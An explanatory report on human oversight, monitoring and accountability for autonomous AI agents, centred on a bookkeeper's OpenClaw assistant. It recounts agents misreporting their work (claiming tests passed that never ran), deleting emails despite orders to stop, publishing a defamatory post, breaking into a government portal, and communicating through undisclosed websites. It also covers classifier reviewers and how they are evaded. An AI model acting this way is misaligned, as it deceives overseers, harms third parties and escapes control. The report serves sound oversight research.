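Narrower permissions leave the model free to choose its steps but give it fewer options. With 5 tools instead of 20, the number of possible ten-step tool sequences falls from about 10¹³ to under 10 million. Which tools the user removes matters more than how many. OpenClaw's standard tools include one that runs commands on the computer. An agent with only that tool has one possible ten-step sequence by this count, yet it could do almost anything the machine's owner could.

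She also has to put the restriction in the right place. *Agents of Chaos* explains that TOOLS.md, a file in OpenClaw's workspace, only gives the model guidance and doesn't control which tools it can use, though an owner might reasonably expect to be able to forbid a tool there. To remove a tool, she has to change the settings that the harness enforces. In the study of thirteen agents, the researchers similarly withheld permission to edit SOUL.md, the file that defines an agent's personality, to keep the personality from drifting.

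Sterling uses a budget to explain why his healthcare billing agents need a central component to approve or refuse their proposals. Two agents share $100,000. One may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000, and neither can see what the other is doing. Each payment is within the budget, but if both agents pay at the same time, they spend $105,000. The central component can see the whole budget, so it approves whichever proposal arrives first and refuses the other.

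Something similar can happen in real billing. A patient who has gone more than 90 days without a positive drug test is entitled to three detailed tests in 90 days. He has one on 23 March, and it is negative. On 26 March a quick screening test detects opioids, and the clinic orders another detailed test to confirm the result. But the positive screening now limits him to one detailed test every seven days, so his insurer won't pay. A billing agent using the records from 23 March would have approved the test, whereas the central component checks the current records.

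The proof that the rules always hold doesn't require listing the possible runs. The system starts in a state that obeys the rules, and the central component accepts a change only if the new state also obeys them. So every state the system can reach obeys the rules, whatever the models write and in whatever order the proposals arrive.

The same component is normally the only one that writes to the append-only log, and each decision produces exactly one entry. An auditor can therefore read the order of decisions from top to bottom, whereas with two separate logs she might have to work out which of 184,756 possible orders had occurred. But the log records only decisions about the system's own state. If a decision depends on outside information, the harness has to record that information correctly, and the proof doesn't cover the harness.

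The guarantee also covers only things that must never happen. It doesn't cover things that must eventually happen, which Sterling leaves to a later paper, so a system that refused every proposal would satisfy these proofs. A person with authority over the system can still approve a change that breaks a rule if the decision has the right format, though this will appear in the log.

### What restriction costs and what still gets through

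Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing rules for agents. They found that monitoring during a run is the most mature approach. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe actions by 65%. However, the guarantees from monitoring cover only single steps or short sequences, and an agent that is stopped from taking unsafe steps may still fail to finish its task.

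In a study that used τ-bench's airline and retail requests, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both correctly and without breaking a rule, because an agent that couldn't take one unsafe route often found another. Dantas and colleagues call this loss the verifier tax. A fixed workflow would stop agents from searching for other routes, but it would also limit them to tasks that someone had planned for.

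Writing the rules is hard too. Engineers often have a language model translate plain English into a formal language that a checker can use. On one benchmark for a common planning language, only 25–34% of the translations had the right meaning, though such translations usually look correct. If the bookkeeper had three rules translated and each had a one-in-three chance of being right, all three would be right about 4% of the time. Otherwise, the checker could correctly prove that her assistant obeys the translated rules, but at least one of them would not mean what she intended.

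Dantas and colleagues have little confidence in the exact figures. They gave their lowest certainty rating to seven of the nine main claims they assessed, because each rests on one or two studies in a narrow field. They consider the verifier tax the most consequential finding in their review, but it comes from a single study that nobody had independently replicated when they searched the literature in May 2026.

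Another objection is that individually harmless steps can be harmful together. Suppose the bookkeeper lets the assistant confirm payment dates, amounts and the town a client is in. A supplier who receives three emails, each containing one of these details, might work out exactly who the client is. This problem is easier to catch than the one in the calendar example because it shows up within a single run. A monitor could stop the third email if it kept track of what the assistant had already disclosed.

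Pandey and colleagues tested an open-weight agent on a problem of this kind, in which disclosures that were each allowed could together go beyond what the user had agreed to. The agent went beyond the agreement in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked only whether each step fitted the user's task made no measurable difference, while one that considered the combination of disclosures eliminated the failures.

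In tests by Pandey and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided every kind of failure without a monitor intervening, which they attribute to the model's own behaviour. An owner who relies on that behaviour would have to test again whenever the provider replaces the model.

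## How much a person can review, approve and stop

If neither tests nor restrictions can rule out another misdirected email, the bookkeeper can check the assistant's work herself, but her attention is limited. Researchers have begun to measure how much attention these checks take and how many mistakes they catch.

### Before, during and after an action

A user can approve an action before the harness carries it out, watch the assistant while it works, or review what it did afterwards. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, and found them overseeing agents at all three stages. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some, for example, treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

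Supervising an agent can protect users, but it is hard to do well. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs. Supervision made them less likely to be manipulated in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they paid less attention to the rest of the page. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the browser, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so fast. A participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that following an agent too closely made you "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it.

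When work starts on a schedule or in response to an event, the user may not be there to approve or watch it. The invoice hook, for example, may start a run while the bookkeeper is asleep or with a client. The harness can restore approval by storing the proposed email and sending it only after she agrees, though a supplier who writes at 22:30 may then wait until morning for a reply. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also recommends reversible actions wherever the task allows them, such as saving a draft instead of sending a message. If the assistant can only save drafts, she can review them later and stop a harmful email before it is sent.

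### What users do with permission prompts

Most of the usage data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which long asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. Resilient Cyber quotes an earlier figure of 93%. Most commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they look harder at a plan than at a single command.

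A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either used that mode or let Claude Code run shell commands without approval.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch from when Claude starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users monitor the work and step in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step, but acknowledges that they may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

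This way of working depends on somebody being at the screen. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, short enough for a user to watch, but nobody is likely to be watching when a heartbeat runs at three in the morning. Questions from the model are better suited to unattended runs, because the harness can keep them until the owner wakes up. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. But a model asks only when it detects something unclear, and the assistant may have detected nothing unclear on Thursday.

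The same study sampled 998,481 tool calls from other companies' software that uses Claude. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic found that it often overestimated human involvement. Two groups of calls resemble the bookkeeper's assistant. Status checks during heartbeats scored 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy, and monitoring email for urgent business messages scored 7.5. Both scored low for risk.

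Anthropic argues from these findings that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic also sells the product, and customers who approve less can leave it running longer. Only Anthropic can see the sessions behind the figures, though the figures may well be right.

### How well people find mistakes

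An approval rate doesn't reveal how many wrong actions people let through. To find that out, researchers plant the mistakes themselves.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and they weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user.

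Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people more like the bookkeeper, all from outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because they had only 18 actions to review and the prompts described each one in plain language.

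Another group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. It blocked only 97 of 245 unrequested actions (39.6%). The group set 114 of its 140 rules to "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Some unrequested actions were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people in the group without rules allowed. Participants felt well in control whichever system they used.

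Finished work is also hard to judge. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company whether an agent had answered web research questions correctly. Half of the answers were wrong, so accepting every answer would have scored 50%. Participants could read the agent's steps, look at its screenshots and search the web themselves. They judged 72.9% of the answers correctly with an ordinary display of the steps, and 77.1% with a new display that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

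The published figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the small gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer right answers. When participants accepted a wrong answer, the new display made them more confident in it, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. In an earlier test by the same researchers, people often accepted wrong answers because the steps looked reasonable.

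In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some faults passed all the checks provided, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed such a fault in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

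Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Longer checking may have helped, but participants who found a fault also needed time to fix it. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the faults and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. By analogy, someone who knows the firm's clients may review the bookkeeper's outgoing mail better than someone who knows OpenClaw.

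Participants also seemed more alert for a while after a visible failure. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed openly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the open failure and the hidden fault. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, owners of assistants that are nearly always right get the least practice at noticing errors.

### How long a day's review would take

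If an assistant wakes up *w* times a day and takes *a* actions per run, and its owner spends *s* seconds on each action, her daily reviewing time is

T = w × a × s

Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant runs 48 times a day and takes six actions each time. Yan's participants spent about 142 seconds on 18 approvals, or roughly 8 seconds each. At that speed, the bookkeeper would need 48 × 6 × 8 = 2,304 seconds, or about 38 minutes a day, to approve every action. Checking each run as a whole might take her as long as the times measured in the other two studies.

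| How she reviews | Time needed | All 48 runs | Only 10 runs with any actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each action, as in Yan's study | 8 seconds per action | 38 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Checks each result, as in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study | 3.9 minutes per run | 3.1 hours | 39 minutes |
| Takes as long as the programmers who resolved hidden faults | 10.8 minutes per run | 8.6 hours | 1.8 hours |

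Six actions per run is a guess, and reviewing an email isn't the same work as reviewing code. The last column allows for heartbeats that trigger no actions. Still, the least demanding method in the table would give her 288 decisions a day, and Anthropic's testers refused only about one dangerous command in 20 after their first 50 prompts.

An assistant's own summaries are quicker to read than its logs, but they can be incomplete or wrong. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final reports with the logs of real coding sessions, drawing on a collection of 5,851 sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and the reports mentioned an average of 9.4% of them. A report has to be shorter than a log, but some reports also made claims that the log didn't support. In one, the agent claimed that all tests had passed when it had only searched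 the test files and never run them. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work. Reports were only slightly less complete in sessions where the developer later had to correct the agent's code, so a reviewer can't tell from a thin report that something went wrong.

The bookkeeper would save more time by choosing which actions to review. If the assistant sends 20 emails a day and she spends a minute on each, reviewing them all takes 20 minutes. If the harness holds only emails that contain an account number, which ordinary code can detect, she might see one or two a day. On Thursday she would have had only one email to compare with a client's file.

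### The deleted inbox

Reviewing an action as it happens is useful only if the owner can stop it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the Meta alignment director whose case prompted Wang and colleagues' compaction tests, found that she could not stop her OpenClaw assistant. According to TechBriefly (2026), it had managed a low-stakes test inbox well for weeks, but after she connected it to her larger main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails despite her instruction to wait.

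Yue noticed the deletions as they were happening. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which she orders the assistant by instant message to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote. She had to run to the Mac mini hosting the assistant and stop the deletions there.

Krebs on Security, TechBriefly and Fortune (2026) all quote Yue's own posts, so they don't independently confirm her account. The OECD lists the case in its database of AI incidents, but the summary in *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) is AI-generated. Her account is still credible because she posted the screenshots and the story was embarrassing for someone in her job.

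Two safeguards failed, and both were only text. The user's instruction to wait was part of the conversation, where compaction can drop it. Her orders to stop were chat messages, which may have had to queue behind the running job. Yan concludes from the case that a person may intervene too late once an agent has started.

If the harness had held every deletion for approval, the emails would have been safe even if the model had not followed her instructions. A stop button should not depend on the model either. It should halt the harness directly and work from a phone. The bookkeeper can test hers by starting a long, harmless job, pressing stop from another room and counting the actions logged afterward.

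### Letting another model review

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users tire of prompts and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Because of this fatigue, developers have started using a second model as a reviewer. In auto mode, a classifier checks tool calls and is meant to block those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for several paid plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

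If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. An always-on assistant with the same rule might reach that limit at night and have to wait until morning for an answer.

The second model can save a lot of prompts, but it doesn't always save much time. In a third group of Yan's study, a model decided beforehand which actions needed the user's approval. Prompts fell from 18 to 10, but the average time fell only from 142 to 120 seconds. The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Its protection was limited because tired or trusting people still made the final decision.

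Anthropic's classifier, which decides on its own whether to allow a command, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers, far more than the testers did. Willison accepts that this is better than constant prompts but points out that 11% of the commands would still have gone through. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed.

Other tests give very different error rates:

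- Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. It missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it.
- Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which it missed 81% of the risky actions. Many of these were changes made through file edits, which bypassed the classifier.
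- In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of attempts without it, so the test shows little about what the reviewer adds.

Anthropic also found that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a model did the grading.

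Models that review logs afterwards can also miss unsupported claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims from agents' reports against the logs by hand and found support for 36% of them. A model given the same task found support for 67%, so an owner who relied on it would have believed many claims that the logs didn't support.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 72% of failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. In 44 runs, a verifying agent approved something wrong. The study found independent judges and rechecking the environment more promising. For the bookkeeper, that would mean a reviewer that opens the client's file and compares the account numbers, instead of reading the assistant's reasons for sending the email.

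Without that comparison, a second model would probably have allowed Thursday's email, since a supplier had asked for an account and the reply contained one. The bookkeeper would then have two models whose decisions she can't explain. If one company supplies both, they may miss the same problems, and text hidden in a supplier's message could mislead the second model as well as the assistant. The bookkeeper will notice when the second model wrongly blocks something, because the work doesn't get done, but she may hear from a client about something it wrongly allowed.

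She can at least measure how often that happens. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) treats the quality of oversight as something to test empirically. She could replace the mail tool with a dummy, plant 30 emails with wrong account numbers among ordinary ones, and count how many the reviewer stops and then how many she stops herself. As with her test runs, catching all 30 wouldn't prove that the reviewer never misses one.

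## What accountability would require

A better filter might prevent another misdirected email, but the client whose bank details went out on Thursday still wants to know who will answer for it. Five parties are in the chain of responsibility for that email, and none of them has the whole record.

| Party | What it holds | What the bookkeeper can get |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Transcripts, ledger, job history, memory files, settings | All of it, until it expires |
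| Developer of the assistant | Source code, release notes, reports of known faults | Most of the same, because the project is public, but nothing about her own runs |
| Model provider | The requests it received and the raw reasoning, for as long as it keeps them | A summary or an encrypted copy of the reasoning, depending on the model and the harness's request |
| Author of an add-on | Its code, and server logs if it calls a server | The code if it is public, and the logs if the author agrees |
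| Operator of the service acted on, here her mail provider | Login and delivery records, the email itself | The records of her own account |

This applies to an assistant that runs on the owner's machine. If she rented a hosted one, its developer would hold most of what she holds here, and she would see only what the developer chose to show her.

Nian and colleagues list as an open problem how several parties, each with part of a record, could reach a joint verdict without anyone collecting all of it. For now, an investigator has to ask each party in turn, which requires knowing who they are.

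### An attack by an agent with no known owner

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month, according to his own account, copied on the Longterm Wiki. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to the library. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The agent behind the account responded with a blog post that accused him of selfishness and drew on his earlier contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite.

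The proposal and the post were public, so anyone could see what the agent had done, but finding its owner was much harder. On 12 February, Willison (2026) concluded that the agent appeared to be running on OpenClaw, citing the crab, shrimp and lobster emoji in its profile, but this at best identified the software, not the owner. According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, the agent was still active on GitHub after the attack, and nobody had claimed responsibility for it.

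The operator came forward in mid-February but remained anonymous. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. He had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine, with its own accounts, and rotated between several models. He also said he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before publication, and he apologised to Shambaugh.

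Several outlets and Shambaugh agree on the public events. The operator's part is harder to check because he controlled the transcripts that would show what he told the agent. Even if he published some of them, readers would have only his selection. He hadn't read the post, but that doesn't settle whether he was responsible, since he had given the agent accounts and let it publish without review.

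Other parties probably had evidence that could identify the operator. GitHub would normally have an email address and connection records for the account, and a model provider would have billing details. If the operator used models from different companies, each company would have only some of the prompts. Shambaugh could have asked a court to order disclosure, but that would have taken time and money, and he would first have had to work out which companies held the evidence.

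### The Medicare portal

The agent that entered an Australian government website in June 2026 clearly belonged to OpenAI, but the government didn't know about the entry for nearly three months, so it had no reason to ask OpenAI about it.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a government health institute, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, run by the agency Services Australia. It found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test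 file.

The break-in happened on 18 June in the United States, between about four and five in the morning of 19 June in eastern Australia. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. OpenAI sent its notice on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in and 29 days after that internal record. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) also dates the access to 18 June, OpenAI's discovery of it to August and the notice to 10 September.

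OpenAI emailed the government at 2.42am on 10 September, using an inbox where members of the public report security problems. Staff did not see the email until the following afternoon, and they confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email.

Services Australia's own systems missed the intrusion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand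 more of the facts first, and that it should have informed those affected much sooner.

OpenAI had the records to find the incident and the money to look for similar cases. It was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. An organisation affected by an assistant that someone runs at home can't expect a search like that.

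The legal consequences have so far been small. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a copy of a news report, says the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish the review's findings. It plans a dedicated AI regulator that can impose "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

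Some headlines overstated the third recommendation, which is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). A company in OpenAI's position therefore still has no general duty in Australia to report such an incident. The government is also weighing an offence of failing to prevent an AI system from doing serious harm, which could make a company answerable for not taking proper precautions even if nobody there intended what the agent did.

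### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed record-keeping rules, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it safely. Under the Act, these people should also be aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

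Articles 19 and 26 require the provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it, to each keep the logs they control for at least six months. OpenClaw's audit ledger, which returns nothing older than 30 days, would fall short unless the owner exported it. For most systems, Article 12 doesn't list the fields a log must contain, so a log might comply and still leave out the approval or the source of the bank details.

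None of these duties is binding yet. In 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Even then, the Act's high-risk rules probably won't cover a general assistant. The list of high-risk uses includes ranking job applicants but not answering payment questions. If the bookkeeper used her assistant to rank applicants, she might take on the provider's duties as well as the deployer's, because she would have changed the system's purpose. The Act also largely exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk or are covered by its bans or its requirement to tell people they are dealing with an AI.

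The Act places no duties on a person who uses an AI system purely for personal, non-professional purposes. Luo, whose agent made him a dating profile, would probably be exempt if he lived in the EU, but the bookkeeper would not, because she uses her assistant for business. The exemption covers only the user, so a developer still has its own duties even if its customers are private individuals.

Data-protection law affects the bookkeeper more immediately. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), her client can ask what information she holds about him and who has received it. She normally has 72 hours after learning of a leak to report it to the data-protection authority, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the client is high, she must tell him too. OpenAI took 29 days from its internal record to its email. The 72-hour rule applies only to personal data,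 so it would not have covered the Medicare case if, as OpenAI says, no personal information was involved.

The GDPR's right to an explanation applies only when a business makes a decision about someone by purely automated means and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian customer whom a phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit check was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles actually applied to his data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell him how different data would have changed the result, which is close to what a counterfactual replay measures.

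Sending an email to the wrong person is probably not a decision of this kind, but refusing credit to a client would be. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems. Under both laws, the person affected makes the demand and the business that used the system must answer it. Neither right lets the bookkeeper demand from her model provider the reasoning she might need to answer.

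### Singapore's framework and the Singapore Consensus

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends giving each agent an identity so that organisations can track what it does and establish who is accountable for it. It also recommends limiting each agent to the tools it needs. The framework is not legally binding.

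Advice to private users tends to be simpler. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), recommends that individuals use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, and that a person review and approve the agents' actions. An assistant that answers clients' payment questions overnight doesn't fit that advice.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which came out of a meeting of researchers, companies and government institutes in May, isn't binding either, but it goes into more detail about who should do what. Its auditability principle is that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and afterwards. It divides the work as follows:

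- Developers of agents build the logging. It should capture inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs and outcomes. It should also capture reasoning, including plans the agent rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. Developers should give users a way to inspect all this.
- Deployers configure the logging for their own situation, protect the logs against tampering, and set up monitoring and alerts.
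- If several agents work together, whoever operates the layer that coordinates them has to keep their records consistent.

In the bookkeeper's case, OpenClaw's developers have the first job. She has the other two, because she is the deployer and the Gateway that coordinates her agents runs on her server. A large company could give those two jobs to a security team.

The principle also has a gap. Agent developers should log reasoning under it, but for a hosted model only the model provider has the raw text, and the principle's practical guidance includes no tasks for model providers. Under another of the ten principles, on traceable identity, model developers should say when a model has changed materially. An investigator could then at least tell whether a replay used the same model.

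### Agent identifiers

That principle also bears on Shambaugh's problem. An agent identifier is a credential that links an agent's actions to someone who can answer for them. The Singapore Consensus recommends that these credentials cover only stated permissions, expire, and be impossible for the agent to transfer.

One method already in use relies on digital signatures:

1. The company that runs the agent creates a private key for signing and publishes a matching public key for checking.
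2. When the agent contacts a website, the company's software signs the request.
3. The website looks up the public key and checks the signature. A forger without the private key can't produce a valid one.
4. The website logs the signer's identity along with the request.

OpenAI signs its ChatGPT agent's web requests this way, and Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, uses the same standard to verify agents.

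Such a signature identifies the company but not the customer whose instructions the agent was following. The OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, therefore recommends that an agent show whom it is acting for instead of logging in as that person. The bookkeeper's sub-agent presumably uses her mail login, so her provider can't distinguish its emails from hers. If the sub-agent had its own credential, the provider could record her name, the sub-agent's identity and the limits of its permission, for example that it may reply to payment questions until the end of the month.

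If OpenAI had signed the test agent's requests, Services Australia could have used its logs to identify the company in June, though somebody would still have had to notice the intrusion. In Shambaugh's case, GitHub could have required agents to carry an identifier that it could trace to an operator if someone complained. But a person who runs OpenClaw at home doesn't have to sign anything, and an agent that uses an ordinary account through a browser can look like a human visitor. Assistants also start sub-agents that may exist for only seconds, so permanent registration wouldn't suit them.

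China is planning a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, capabilities and certification. A public register of owners would go further, and might let websites track everything a person's assistant does. A pseudonym that GitHub or a court could trace would have been enough for Shambaugh, who didn't need the operator's name to be public.

### Other people's privacy

Full logs create a similar problem, because they contain the messages of people who never chose to use an assistant. A transcript that proves what happened on Thursday may also contain another client's divorce settlement. The GDPR requires the bookkeeper to keep only the personal data she needs, and only for as long as she needs it, while an auditor would like her to keep everything. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and suggest recording selectively, redacting, restricting access or storing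 fingerprints, but they have not established which of these methods preserves enough detail for an audit.

The log could store only a fingerprint of each email, while the bookkeeper keeps the text separately. If a dispute arises, she would give the auditor only the disputed email, and the auditor would recalculate its fingerprint and compare it with the one in the log. The other clients' emails would stay private.

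The fingerprint of an account number alone would be easy to reverse. An eight-digit number has only 100 million possible values, and an ordinary computer could try them all in about a minute. The harness should therefore add a long random number to each text before calculating the fingerprint, and store that number with the text. If a client later has the right to have his data deleted, the user can delete both the text and the number, and the chain of fingerprints remains intact. But then nobody can recover the text, so the user may want to wait until any dispute is over.

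### Trade secrets and interested parties

Model providers have their own reason to hold back evidence, since a competitor could use a model's raw reasoning to train its own. The Court of Justice addressed a similar conflict in the credit case, where it held that a company claiming an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see.

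The same approach might work for an assistant's reasoning. If the bookkeeper's harness kept the encrypted copy from Thursday, the provider could decrypt it for an auditor whom both sides accept, and the auditor would report only what relates to the email. For one email, though, the audit might cost more than the damage.

Even complete records may not convince anyone if they come only from a party with something to lose. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the Medicare agent had accessed patient records. That may well be right, but it rests on OpenAI's search of its own data. Services Australia confirmed that the vulnerability existed, but that doesn't establish what the agent read. Company reviews can also be incomplete. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* reports that six groups of outside investigators found that OpenAI's agents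 had used more than ten undisclosed websites to communicate during a test that restricted them from posting on the web.

The bookkeeper's client has just as little reason to accept a transcript from the bookkeeper's computer. An outside witness for her log would help, as would the supplier's copy of the email and the mail provider's delivery record, which the bookkeeper doesn't control.

### The Auditability Card

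People choosing an assistant could at least find out what evidence it will leave. Nian and colleagues propose that developers publish an Auditability Card with answers to six questions about a system. The first five correspond to the five parts of a verdict, and the sixth is what happens when logs are missing. Nian and colleagues filled in a partial card for their AEGIS firewall. The last column gives the answers that follow from OpenClaw's documentation.

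| Question | AEGIS | OpenClaw with default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions does it record? | Tool calls with arguments, output, time and policy decision | Runs and tool calls in the ledger, arguments and results in transcripts |
| Which phases does it cover? | Allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls, but not delegation | Starts, ends and blocked calls, approvals for 30 days, sub-agents in their own transcripts |
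| Which rules can a machine check? | Structural rules, with the decision stored beside each call | Some rules about tools and times, others only from transcripts |
| Whom does it identify? | The component that made the call, and its session | The agent and session, but not who started the run |
| What protects the record? | Signatures and a hash chain | Little that would stop the owner from changing the database |
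| What if logs are missing? | It depends on outside evidence | It depends on transcripts, job history and any outside copies |

Nian and colleagues want research papers and benchmarks to include the card. Agent software could generate part of the card from its own settings, which would help an owner who has changed the defaults. Marketplaces could refuse skills that lack the relevant information about their origin.

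The card would be easy to produce, but developers would be describing their own products, and the proposal doesn't provide for anyone to check the answers. The six questions also don't cover how long the records last or who may see them.

The final table covers what she, Shambaugh and Services Australia each lacked, along with the other requirements, and who could supply them today.

| Requirement | Who could meet it now | What stands in the way |
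|---|---|---|
| A record of each action, its approval and the source of its content | The assistant's developer | OpenClaw's owners have to piece much of this together from transcripts |
| Records that outlast a dispute | The owner, by keeping copies elsewhere | She has to start before anything goes wrong, and the copies contain her clients' mail |
| Evidence that nobody changed the log | The owner, with an outside witness | It covers only events that reached the log |
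| A link from the agent to an answerable person | Platforms such as GitHub, and companies that host agents | People who run their own agents can avoid identifying them |
| The reasoning behind an action | The model provider, or the owner if she runs an open-weight model | Providers withhold the raw text, which may not explain the action anyway |
| A stop control that works without the model | The assistant's developer | The owner has to test it herself |
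| Prompt notice to those affected | Whoever discovers the harm | Many reporting duties cover personal data but not an agent's other misbehaviour |
| An explanation for the person affected | The owner, as deployer | She may need evidence that only the model provider has |
| An independent investigation of the kind METR wants | Outside experts, if the developer gives them access | It costs far too much for one misdirected email |
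| A published Auditability Card | Any developer | Nobody requires one or checks the answers |
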